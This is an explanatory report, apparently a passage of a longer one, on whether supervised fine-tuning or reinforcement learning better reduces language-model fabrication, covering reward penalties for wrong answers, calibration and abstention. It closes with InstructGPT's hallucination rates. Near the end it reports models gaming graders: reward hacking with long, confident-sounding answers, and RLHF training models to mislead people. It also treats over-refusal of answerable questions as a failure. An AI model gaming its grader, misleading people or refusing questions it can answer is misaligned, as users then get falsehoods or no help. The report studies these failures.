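# Supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning against hallucination: imitating demonstrations and penalising guesses

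## Fabricated answers and the two ways of training against them

A large language model produces text by repeatedly choosing the next word, or piece of a word, according to probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. When asked for a fact it never learned, it does the same and often produces a fluent but false answer. Researchers call this hallucination, though they also use the word for several other errors. This report uses it to mean fabrication, in which a model that lacks the knowledge states a false answer as fact.

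Developers can train against fabrication in two main ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability a pretrained model assigns to example answers, called demonstrations, written by people or another model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. Some researchers think SFT teaches the model to guess, because it learns to imitate answers even when it lacks the knowledge behind them. They think RL can undo this habit by penalising false answers.

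In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and requested a date only if the model knew it. The model gave a different date in each of three attempts (3 July, 15 June and 1 January), and all were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. The disagreement between the dates suggests that the model had no date stored, rather than a wrong one.

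### Fabrication and its neighbours

A model can also answer incorrectly when the information it needs is in the text it was given. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for hallucination, calls an answer that conflicts with the supplied text an intrinsic hallucination. In its example, a document says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, the user asks where the games took place according to the document, and the model replies "Paris". The games did take place in Paris, but the reply is an error because the user asked about the document. The other category, extrinsic hallucination, covers answers that conflict with the training data or have no support in it, such as a description of the collections of a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, or an invented birthday.

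A model that repeats a common misconception may be reproducing its training data quite accurately. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, observe that developers want a model to be aware of a misconception that half the population believes, but not to assert it in half of its answers. The model may well have the true answer available, in which case it needs to select that answer rather than say "I don't know". Bang and colleagues therefore treat TruthfulQA, a benchmark of misconceptions, as a test of factuality rather than hallucination. They also class outdated answers as factuality errors, such as when a model whose training data stops in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics.

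These boundaries are not settled. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) traces several redefinitions of hallucination as models moved from narrow tasks to open-ended writing, and notes that the definition determines what a benchmark measures. Training experiments mostly ignore the distinctions. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), for instance, counts every incorrect answer as a hallucination. This approximation is tolerable for obscure factual questions that the model must answer from memory, but worse when the experimenters supply documents, because a wrong answer may then come from misreading them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, give every model in their comparison five Wikipedia passages per question, so their error rates combine fabrication and misreading.

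### The order of training and the objectives

During pretraining, a model learns to predict a large corpus and picks up both facts and a general sense of what a plausible answer looks like. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage leads to errors even if the corpus contains none. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which no pattern predicts, the expected error rate of a well-fitted pretrained model is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Models therefore fabricate answers before anyone applies SFT or RL, and the dispute is about which of the two reduces fabrication.

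SFT usually follows pretraining, and RL follows SFT. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the two methods' objectives side by side. Let x be a question, y an answer, and π(y|x) the probability that the model gives y when asked x.

SFT: maximise E[log π(y|x)], where x and y both come from a fixed dataset.

RL: maximise E[r(x, y)], where x comes from a dataset, the model itself samples y, and r is the reward.

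E stands for the average. An SFT example on the birthday question would pair the question with the correct date, and training would raise the probability of that date. Other answers must become less likely as a result, but the objective does not specify whether these should be the wrong dates or "I don't know".

The effect of RL depends on the reward r. Suppose the model gives the correct birthday 5% of the time, a wrong date 90% of the time and "I don't know" 5% of the time. Under a binary reward, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, the expected reward is 0.05, and it stays at 0.05 if the model replaces every wrong date with "I don't know". Under a three-way reward of +1 for correct, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for wrong, the expected reward starts at −0.85, and the same change raises it to +0.05. Only the three-way reward therefore trains the model to stop inventing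 dates it can't get right.

The two objectives are closely related. Both updates raise or lower log π(y|x) for particular answers, and RL multiplies the change by the reward. Jiang and colleagues show that SFT is a special case of RL in which only an exact match with the demonstration earns a reward. The two methods still differ in whose answers the model learns from. Jiang and colleagues use "RL" to mean on-policy RL, which trains on answers sampled from the current model, so the model's own wrong dates appear in training and receive a score.

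For open-ended questions nobody has an answer key, and developers often obtain r from human judgement. In RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and the developers fit a reward model that predicts which one a person would prefer. The RL stage then maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π₀),

where π₀ is the model as it stood before RL (usually after SFT), KL measures how far the new model has moved from it, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. It does not make the reward model a judge of truth. Mitchell (2023), in *Towards More Truthful LLMs*, a guest lecture at Stanford, pointed out that deciding whether an answer is accurate is much harder than deciding whether one likes it, so human preferences encourage truth only weakly.

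Direct preference optimisation (DPO) sits between SFT and RL. Rafailov and colleagues start from the penalised objective above, whose exact solution is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

with Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities for each question add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β·log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β·log Z(x). When two answers to the same question compete, Z(x) cancels, so the model's own probabilities can stand in for a reward model. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, DPO minimises

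−E[log σ(β·log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β·log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)])],

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round weigh more heavily in the update.

On the birthday question, the preferred answer might be "I don't know" and the rejected one "3 July". DPO then lowers the odds of "3 July" relative to "I don't know", whereas plain SFT makes no such comparison. But the pairs come from a fixed set, so if the model switches from 3 July to 15 June, there may be no pair that mentions the new date. On-policy RL would score that date as soon as the model sampled it. Papers differ on whether DPO counts as RL. Rafailov and colleagues describe it as free of RL, while Zhang and colleagues list a method that uses it among their RL baselines.

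### Abstention, calibration and the knowledge boundary

Abstention means declining to answer, usually by saying "I don't know". Graders also see many replies that fall between a date and a refusal. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with three grades that later work has widely adopted. A correct reply contains the reference answer and does not contradict it. An incorrect reply contradicts it, even with a hedge. A reply counts as not attempted if it leaves the answer out without contradicting it. For the birthday question, "sometime in autumn" is therefore not attempted, and "3 July, I think, but I'm not certain" is incorrect.

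Calibration is agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues use the old comparison with a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. Applying this to a language model requires a definition of confidence. In SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues asked the model for a percentage, and separately asked each question 100 times and measured how often the most common answer appeared. The stated percentages were consistently too high for the 2024 models they tested. Zhang and colleagues instead average the probabilities the model assigned to the words it produced.

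The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.318, an average gap of about 32 percentage points, for Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from 2024, on a standard set of search-engine questions. Good calibration does not by itself prevent fabrication. A model that is 10% sure the answer is 3 July, and is right on one such question in ten, is perfectly calibrated, but if it states the date without qualification, it will usually be wrong. Calibration matters because it gives the model a sound basis for abstaining.

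The knowledge boundary is the line between questions a given model can reliably answer and those it cannot. Researchers have to estimate it by sampling. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) draw 256 answers to each training question and mark the question as outside the model's knowledge if none is correct. This is a generous test, because a question in such experiments can count as known even if the right answer turned up only once. A model that picked dates uniformly at random would get a birthday right at least once in 256 tries about half the time, although real models do not guess uniformly.

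A model over-refuses when it abstains on questions it could answer correctly. Zhang and colleagues sampled more replies to questions on which Llama 3 had said "I don't know". When the model did answer, it was mostly wrong on many of these questions, but it was right more than half the time on some and nearly always on a few.

### Scores, and what they hide

Take N questions, of which a model answers C correctly and I incorrectly and abstains on A. Four scores recur in the experiments:

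- Precision is C/(C + I), the share of attempted answers that are correct. SimpleQA's name for it is "correct given attempted".
- Truthfulness is (C + A)/N, the share of questions on which the model did not give a wrong answer.
- Correct minus incorrect is (C − I)/N. Abstentions count as zero.
- The F-score combines precision with the share of all questions answered correctly, and works out at 2C/(2C + 2I + A).

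The names vary between papers. Zhang and colleagues use "truthfulness" as above and call correct minus incorrect "effective reliability". In TruthRL, Wei and colleagues call correct minus incorrect "truthfulness", so identical behaviour can score 80% for truthfulness in one paper and 10% in another.

A hypothetical example shows how much these scores depend on how often a model answers. The model would get 40 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. Its knowledge is the same in every row below, but it answers fewer questions from one row to the next, keeping the answers with the highest confidence.

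| Questions answered | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Precision | Truthfulness | Correct minus incorrect | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40% | 40% | −20% | 40% |
| The surest 50 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 60% | 80% | +10% | 40% |
| The surest 10 | 9 | 1 | 90 | 90% | 99% | +8% | 16% |
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 | undefined | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Precision more than doubles from the first row to the third, while the number of correct answers falls from 40 to 9. Truthfulness is a worse target because a model that never answers gets a perfect score. Correct minus incorrect is less prone to this problem because, on average, it rises with each extra answer that is more likely right than wrong and falls with each that is more likely wrong. Someone more concerned about errors can raise the penalty. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer,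 which makes answering worthwhile only above confidence t. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, which gives correct minus incorrect, and at t = 0.9 it is 9.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge in the SimpleQA paper that the F-score rewards a model for guessing whenever it is at least half sure. The threshold is actually lower, since a guess raises the score on average if its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. In the table, the 50 extra guesses are right only 20% of the time, yet the F-score stays at 40%. Despite this weakness, *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of the benchmark, keeps both the grades and the F-score.

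The two scores also rank real models differently. On the original SimpleQA, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 38.2% of questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly, and hardly ever abstained. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% incorrectly, and abstained on 35.0%. GPT-4o has the higher F-score (38.4 against 35.0), but Claude has the higher precision (44.5% against 38.0%). Both models date from 2024 and have long been superseded, but the difference in ranking does not depend on their age.

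Long answers need a different unit of scoring because a biography may contain dozens of statements, some true and some not. The standard approach, as Mitchell described it, is to break the answer into atomic claims and judge each one separately. Claim-level precision is the share of those claims that are correct. Like ordinary precision, it can be raised by saying less. A biography with 15 correct claims out of 20 scores 75%, and cutting it to the safest 8 claims, 7 of them correct, raises the score to 87.5% but discards 8 true statements. The percentage therefore has to be reported with the number of correct claims, or at least the length of the answer.

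### The question

A comparison of SFT with RL should start from the same pretrained model, with the same knowledge, and report how many false answers each method removes and how many correct ones it loses. In the invented case, moving from the first row to the second removes 40 false answers and loses 10 correct ones.

A comparison of SFT and RL should also separate the training method from the treatment of abstention, which experiments often vary together. SFT can include demonstrations of "I don't know", and RL can use a reward that gives no credit for it. If SFT on answers alone performs worse than RL with a penalty for errors, the result may be due as much to the treatment of abstention as to the difference between imitation and reward. A fairer test gives both methods the same questions, the same supporting documents if any, and an equal opportunity to learn when to abstain.

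## The argument that imitation teaches guessing and reward can stop it

### What an imitator copies

The argument starts from a general problem with imitation. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021), a report from the AI laboratory DeepMind, describes a system that learns to predict an expert's behaviour and then acts on its own predictions. In the report's example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was in it, but the records leave out what the expert knew beforehand.

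The model works well as a predictor. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts a prize with certainty, which is correct because this expert never misses. If the model has to choose a box itself, it has no information, so it picks one at random. If it then treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, it predicts with certainty that the prize is in the box it picked, although the real chance is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

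The error comes from a hidden common cause. In the records, the location of the prize, θ, determined which box the expert chose, so the choice was evidence about the location. The location doesn't influence the model's own choice of box, a, so that choice is not evidence. The model computes P(θ = a | a) = 1, when it should compute P(θ = a | do(a)) = 1/2, where do(a) means that the model chose a itself and learned nothing about θ by doing so. For language, the report gives the example of a fast-food assistant that announces cheeseburgers and then treats its own sentence as evidence about the menu. Similarly, a model that has just given someone's birthday as "3 July" might continue as if the date had been written by somebody who knew it.

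The model acts without the knowledge that the expert had, and then treats its own guess as evidence. The correction with do(a) fixes only the second error. The model still opens a box at random, because no expert in the records declined to open one. The correction also doesn't require RL. Ortega and colleagues show that supervised training can teach it, if the error signals for the model's own actions differ from those for its observations. They add that RL researchers normally avoid the mistake because they keep the agent's actions outside the probabilistic model. So the 2021 report explains how imitation can go wrong, but gives only limited support to the idea that RL is the solution.

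By December 2021, AI-safety researchers were applying the problem of missing knowledge to language models such as GPT-3. A person who writes a demonstration draws on knowledge h that the prompt doesn't contain. A perfect imitator would match the overall distribution

P(y|x) = Σ P(h)·P(y|x, h),

which averages over everything the writer might have known. As Ortega and colleagues note for the general case, drawing an action from such a sum amounts to drawing a value of h according to its plausibility and then acting as the expert would with that h. On the birthday question, the imitator in effect draws a plausible birthday and then writes with the assurance of someone who has looked it up.

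The model can also be more capable or know more than the person it imitates. A model that is better at mental arithmetic than that person will still use a calculator as often as they did, and a model that knows more facts may hide some of them. The writer could in principle put all the relevant knowledge into the prompt, but people leave out a great deal without noticing, and the model gives no sign that anything is missing. RL looked like a possible remedy because a model that is too confident, or not confident enough, gets less reward than a calibrated one. That holds only if the reward measures what the developers care about, and the same researchers worried that it often would not.

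### Schulman and Goldberg

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the argument widely known in a lecture at Berkeley in April 2023. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, he said that a pretrained network contains a kind of knowledge graph, a store of linked facts, and that fine-tuning teaches the model a function that reads answers out of the store.

Suppose the fine-tuning data pairs a question about the genre of Star Wars with the answer "Sci-Fi", and a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo". If the store already contains the first fact, the model learns only to report it. If the second fact is missing from the store, the function has nothing to read out, and the model learns to guess, even though both answers in the data are correct. Schulman also warned that wrong answers in the data teach the model to withhold facts it does have.

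The people who write the data can't easily avoid this, since they don't know which facts the model has stored. Schulman expected the same problem when developers train a small model on a larger model's output, as in Alpaca. The small model has stored fewer facts, so he predicted that it would learn to fabricate more often.

His remedy combined SFT and RL. The SFT data should include replies that express uncertainty, challenge a false premise or admit a mistake, so that the model can produce them. RL would then teach the model when to use them. This claim is more modest than the one people often took from the lecture, because it still relies on SFT.

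*Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023), an essay from the same month, restated the argument and drew a stronger conclusion. Yoav Goldberg, an NLP researcher, had wondered why anyone needed RL when training on demonstrations seemed to work. He gave more weight to negative feedback than to the common explanation that an answer can be worded in many acceptable ways and SFT trains the model on only one, which he found intuitive but not convincing. A careless teacher who shows only correct examples can mislead a learner by leaving out important ones, but a learner who can propose an answer and be told it is wrong is much harder to mislead.

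Goldberg's main argument concerns questions that a model must answer from memory, not summaries of a supplied text or creative writing. When the model knows the answer to a training question, SFT correctly teaches it to connect the question with that answer. When it doesn't, it may memorise the pair, which is harmless but of little use for other questions, or it may generalise and learn to produce something that looks like an answer whether or not it knows one. Developers can't remove the harmful examples because they can't identify them. Goldberg concluded that SFT on such questions "teaches the model to lie" and that developers must therefore use RL. Under RL, an invented answer may occasionally score well, but most will be wrong, so over time the model should learn to rely on what it knows or abstain.

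That last step needs a score that ranks abstention above a wrong answer, which a binary reward does not do. Goldberg had in mind very high scores for correct answers, medium-low scores for abstention and strongly negative scores for errors, and he warned that the balance would be hard to get right. He also counted as RL any method that applies an external score to the model's own answers, so his "must" is a claim about feedback in general rather than any particular algorithm.

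He saw a further problem with training an open model to copy a GPT model's output. The open model learns to fabricate when the GPT model states facts that the open model lacks, and it learns to refuse when the GPT model abstains on questions that the open model could have answered. This would happen even if the GPT model were perfectly honest, because its demonstrations would reflect its own knowledge rather than the open model's.

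### The two objectives side by side

The difference between the methods shows up in a short derivation. Let a(x) be the probability that the model answers question x at all, rather than abstaining, and let q(y|x) be the probability that its answer is y once it does answer. For any reply that gives an answer,

log π(y|x) = log a(x) + log q(y|x).

If every demonstration answers its question, SFT raises both terms. The derivative of the first term with respect to a(x) is 1/a(x), which is always positive. Training therefore pushes the model towards answering every question, regardless of whether its own answer would be true.

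The second term pushes towards the correct answer, which may be enough to prevent errors on the training questions. Errors are more likely on new questions, because imitation can pass on the habit of answering much more easily than the knowledge that made answering reasonable for the demonstrator. Learning that the Han Solo film is called *Solo* doesn't help a model work out Adam Kalai's birthday, but learning that a question should get an answer affects how it responds to both questions.

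For RL, let p(x) be the probability that the model's answer is correct, and let the reward be +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −c for a wrong answer. The expected reward is

a(x)·[p(x) − c·(1 − p(x))].

Its derivative with respect to a(x) is p(x) − c·(1 − p(x)), which is positive only if

p(x) > c/(1 + c).

The model gains by answering above this threshold and by abstaining below it. A penalty of 4, for example, gives a threshold of 0.8. Kalai and colleagues propose the same deduction for tests, but they calculate the penalty from the threshold.

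Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 0.05 chance on each of 40 harder ones. If it answers all 100, it can expect 54 + 2 = 56 correct answers and 6 + 38 = 44 wrong ones. If it abstains on the 40 hard questions, it can expect to lose 2 correct answers and avoid 38 wrong ones. The table shows the policy with the highest expected reward at each penalty.

| Penalty c | Threshold | Best policy | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Expected reward |
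|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Answer all 100 | 56 | 44 | 0 | 56 |
| 1 | 0.5 | Answer the 60 | 54 | 6 | 40 | 48 |
| 4 | 0.8 | Answer the 60 | 54 | 6 | 40 | 30 |
| 19 | 0.95 | Abstain on everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

With no penalty, the reward is binary and guessing on the hard questions earns 2 points. With a penalty of 1, answering everything would earn only 56 − 44 = 12 points, against 48 for abstaining on the hard questions. The results for penalties of 1 and 4 are identical because no question in the example has a probability of a correct answer between 0.5 and 0.8. A penalty of 19 is too high because answering has a negative expected reward even with a 90% chance of being right, so the model gives up 54 correct answers to avoid 6 errors.

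Papers define the reward differently, but the same threshold rule covers their versions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) fixes the reward at +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and adjusts the reward for "I don't know". If that reward is s, answering has the higher expected reward when p > (1 + s)/2, so s = 0.6 gives the same threshold as a penalty of 4. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give r for a correct answer, b for abstaining and nothing for an error, so answering has the higher expected reward when pr > b. They trace this comparison to Chow's 1970 rule for when a classifier should decline to classify. Adding c to every reward in the penalty scheme above gives b = c and r = 1 + c, so the threshold is again c/(1 + c).

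The reward depends on whether the answer is true, not on the model's confidence, which the trainers usually can't observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains why checking the answer can be enough, using the example of a football referee. An infallible video review checks every decision after the match, and the referee earns a reward for each correct one. The referee's best strategy is to call what they believe to be true, even though the belief will sometimes be wrong and the review can't observe it. A model that can abstain is in a similar position, except that it must also judge whether its belief is strong enough to be worth stating.

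Schulman also wanted models to learn when to express uncertainty, and a reward with more levels can teach this in principle. Suppose an unhedged answer earns +1 if correct and −4 if wrong, a hedged answer earns +0.5 if correct and −0.5 if wrong, and abstaining earns 0. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, the model would do best to abstain when p is below 0.5, hedge when it is between 0.5 and 0.875, and answer without hedging when it is above 0.875.

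Schulman was dissatisfied with the reward models of the time because these calculations depend heavily on the size of each reward. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's reward model predicted which of two answers was better, but gave no useful signal of how much better. Suppose people always prefer a correct answer to "I don't know", and "I don't know" to a wrong answer. That ordering is consistent with a penalty of 0.1 for a wrong answer, which makes guessing worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 9%, and with a penalty of 9, which raises that threshold to 90%. A reward model fitted to comparisons does output numbers, but the gaps between them reflect how consistently people prefer one answer to another, which may have little to do with how much harm an error does.

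### Whether a model can tell what it knows

The derivation assumes the model can act on p(x) separately for each question. Suppose instead that it can't distinguish the 60 easy questions from the 40 hard ones, and assigns every question a 56% chance of being answered correctly. It will then answer all of them if the penalty is 1 and abstain on all of them if the penalty is 4. No penalty will make it answer only the easy ones. The case for RL therefore depends on the empirical premise that the model has some internal signal of whether it can answer a question correctly.

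Even with such a signal, training may not reach the best policy. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on grade-school mathematics with a reward for "I don't know". Before RL, the model was right on about 70% of the training problems it answered. When the reward for abstaining was high enough relative to the reward for a correct answer, every run ended with the model answering at most a fifth of the held-out problems. Mathematics differs from factual recall, but the result shows that an update meant for one question can change how the model responds to others.

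Early evidence on the premise was discouraging. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested whether the language models T5, BART and GPT-2 assigned probabilities to their answers that matched how often they were right. They concluded that the models were clearly not calibrated, although further adjustments improved their calibration.

Two years later, larger models did better. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with size. The researchers then had each model answer open questions and estimate the probability that each answer was true. The estimates separated right answers from wrong ones but tended to be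 too high. Showing a model several of its other attempts at the question improved its estimates.

They also trained models to estimate, from the question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly. This is closer to what abstention requires. Models learned to do it well on the kinds of question they had trained on. A model trained only on trivia could still predict to some extent which mathematics, story-completion and programming problems it could solve, but its probabilities on these tasks were poorly calibrated. The estimate also rose, as it should, when the prompt included a relevant document.

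Poor calibration on new tasks is a limited problem for RL, which needs only a signal that is higher for known answers than for unknown ones, even if the model can't report a correct percentage. The reward then teaches the model how high the signal must be before it answers. But if the signal runs too high on a different kind of question, a threshold learned on trivia will be too low for those questions.

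A subtler doubt about these results is that a model could predict its own success by learning which questions are hard in general, without any access to its own knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by comparing two models of roughly equal ability that had different pretraining data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, so some of the signal seems specific to the model. They described a related effect, from training each model on the other's record of successes, as small. The difference between general difficulty and a model's own knowledge may not matter for common facts, since easy questions are mostly the ones a model knows, but it matters more for an obscure fact that happened to appear often in one model's training data.

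When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one of the options with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell significantly. Rejecting every candidate answer seems to be harder for these models than choosing between candidates, which would be a problem for anyone who wants a model to say "none of these".

Mitchell described experiments by Burns and colleagues, who trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity to predict whether a statement was true, without using labelled examples. The classifiers were at least as accurate as the model's own answers to direct questions. This suggests that a model may have a better estimate of the truth than its answers reflect, and training could close that kind of gap. However, predicting whether statements are true does not directly test whether the model can detect that it lacks an answer.

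*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) reports a more direct finding. The study used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into simpler components, to find directions in that activity that indicate whether the model recognises a person, film or other entity. Changing the activity along these directions could make the model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent attributes for unknown entities when it would otherwise have refused, so the recognition signal causally affects whether the model answers. The autoencoders came from the base model, before any chat training, yet the directions also controlled refusals in the chat model, which suggests that fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism.

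This fits Schulman's picture well. Pretraining gives the model a sense of what is familiar, and later training connects that sense to the decision to answer. But being familiar with an entity is only a rough guide to whether the model knows a particular fact about it. A model might recognise Adam Kalai from his papers without having seen his birthday, and the recognition signal would then favour answering when the model should abstain.

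Preference training can also weaken the signal. Mitchell noted in his lecture that models were by default worse calibrated after RLHF than before it, although asking them to state a probability in words helped. Kadavath and colleagues found the same deterioration in their own RLHF models, but a simple adjustment to the spread of the probabilities repaired much of it on several tests. The information had largely survived, although the probabilities no longer reflected it directly. The evidence supports a limited version of the premise. Large models have a useful but imperfect signal of what they know, and it is least reliable on kinds of question that the training didn't cover.

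### Objections

One of several readers who objected in the comments under Goldberg's essay pointed out that Schulman treats fine-tuning as a small change on top of a fixed store of facts. If the training updates every weight, the model may add "Solo" to the store and answer from it the next time someone asks. The commenter compared this to pretraining, which is not generally thought to teach models to lie.

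Goldberg had already conceded that a model might memorise the pair. He was concerned about what else it learns, and the derivation above gives a reason to take that seriously, because training also pushes the model to answer questions whose answers it was never given. The comparison with pretraining is also weaker than it looks, because Kalai and colleagues later proved that pretraining itself produces errors on arbitrary facts. The derivation doesn't show how quickly a real network stores the new fact or how far the habit of guessing spreads, but experiments that fine-tune models on facts they don't know can measure both.

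A second objection is that guessing comes from demonstrations that always answer, not from imitation itself, since demonstrations can also abstain. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How* (2024) describes an SFT dataset in which "I don't know" replaces the answers to questions unfamiliar to the model, and an RL reward that scores uncertain replies above wrong ones. Both are meant to make an uncertain reply the model's default on unfamiliar questions. In the 100-question example, demonstrations that abstain on exactly the 40 hard questions would teach the same policy as a penalty of 1.

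Goldberg thought this difficult because developers don't know what the model knows. They might teach it never to answer questions about people, for instance, but it should abstain only when it lacks the answer. The difficulty is smaller than he suggested, since developers can estimate what the model knows by sampling its answers before they write the labels. RL still has a narrower advantage, because the labels go out of date as the model's knowledge changes, whereas on-policy scoring uses the model's current answers. So Goldberg was wrong that developers must use RL, though it may still work better.

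Goldberg himself raised a problem with RL here, which is that a model that never says "I don't know" is never rewarded for saying it. For example, the popular method GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples a group of answers to the same question, compares each score with the group's average, and reinforces the answers that score above it. If all eight answers to the birthday question are wrong dates, each scores −1, so the average is also −1 and the model learns nothing from them.

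Bottman and Oblomkov express this as a formula. If h is the probability of one of two possible decisions, such as answering or abstaining, the average push from a question is proportional to h(1 − h) multiplied by the difference in expected reward. The push vanishes as h approaches 0 or 1, however large the difference in reward. If a model abstains once in a thousand replies, fewer than 1% of groups of eight replies will contain an abstention. If it abstains once in twenty, about a third will. Goldberg's solution was a cold start, a short stage of SFT before RL that teaches the model to say "I don't know" in some cases. RL then depends on imitation for the behaviour it is supposed to teach, and both Goldberg and Schulman were content with that.

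The last objection is that the derivation assumes a grader who knows the truth, whereas the grader in RLHF is a model of human preferences. Two years before Schulman's lecture, *Truthful AI* (2021) argued that this kind of training promotes truthfulness only if people reliably penalise falsehoods, which people who click on headlines or adverts are unlikely to do. Schulman agreed that RLHF relied on human approval, or "what's convincing, what sounds right". He added that people who compare answers sometimes lack the information to check them, and that long answers are hard to score because they usually mix true statements with false or misleading ones.

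A model can exploit such a grader. In teaching slides on RLHF, Lambert describes reward hacking in which long, confident-sounding answers score well without being more helpful. Typically, the reward keeps rising while independent tests of quality first improve and then decline. If sounding confident raises the score, RL will train the model to sound confident, and it could make fabrication worse than imitation did.

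Researchers disagree about how far this goes in practice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, argues that RLHF can unintentionally train models to mislead people. *Is the Evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, a review of that paper's code on the forum LessWrong, attributes a significant part of the findings to major bugs that made the setup unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. The dispute is about the size of the effect in one set of experiments, but the incentive exists wherever a grader prefers a confident falsehood to an honest "I don't know".

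An answer key removes much of the problem for short questions. Goldberg proposed using the human-written answers from an SFT dataset as the key. The model writes its own answer, and a second model, trained to recognise when two texts mean the same thing, compares it with the human one, so the first model no longer has to copy the demonstrations. In April 2023, though, the prominent examples of RL on language models used human preferences, and another reader of Goldberg's essay thought the published numbers contradicted his argument. In a figure from OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Schulman had co-written, the models hallucinated more after RLHF than after SFT alone.

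## What the first models trained on human preferences showed

### InstructGPT's hallucination rate

The result that this reader cited comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which OpenAI published more than a year before Schulman's lecture. The researchers started with GPT-3, a pretrained model, in sizes of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for roughly 13,000 prompts, which the researchers used for SFT. The contractors also ranked four to nine model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers fitted a reward model to these rankings and trained against it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an RL algorithm. InstructGPT is the version that mixed some ordinary pretraining into the RL stage to preserve skills that RL otherwise weakened.

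Contractors marked whether each output contained a hallucination. The reported rates cover closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a text or answering questions about it, where the output should add nothing that is not in the input. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the announcement of January 2022, gives rates of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for SFT and 17.2% for InstructGPT, with all three model sizes combined. The paper gives 21% for InstructGPT. On either figure, InstructGPT hallucinated about half as often as GPT-3, the comparison OpenAI emphasised, but more than twice as often as the SFT models.

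In the comments on Goldberg's essay, one reader took this as evidence against the whole argument for RL. Another replied that the chart was misleading because it combined the three model sizes. By that reader's account of the appendix, SFT did better than InstructGPT only at 175 billion parameters, and by a smaller margin than InstructGPT's lead on other ratings, such as following explicit constraints. This is hard to reconcile with the combined rates. If the three sizes counted equally and SFT had no advantage at the two smaller ones, its advantage at the largest would have to be at least 28 percentage points to produce the overall gap of 9.4. InstructGPT's overall lead on another rating, being appropriate for a customer assistant, was only 2.2 points.

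The gap between 7.8% and 17.2% combines the effect of RL with that of a different SFT stage. Ouyang and colleagues trained the SFT models in the chart on the demonstrations for 16 passes, but started RL from models trained for only 2 passes, with some pretraining data mixed in. Length may also matter, because a model that imitates short answers has fewer opportunities to add something unsupported. The demonstrations for contractor-written prompts averaged 38 tokens (words or pieces of words), and half had no more than 18.

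The rating also tests a different kind of error from the one Schulman and Goldberg discussed. Their argument depends on the demonstrator knowing something the model doesn't, but a person summarising an article works from the same text the model receives. Goldberg wrote that supervised training was very effective for such tasks, so he would have expected a low rate for SFT. The result does refute the broader claim that RLHF always reduces hallucination compared with SFT, but it doesn't show what happens when the model has to recall a fact.

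### Answers from memory

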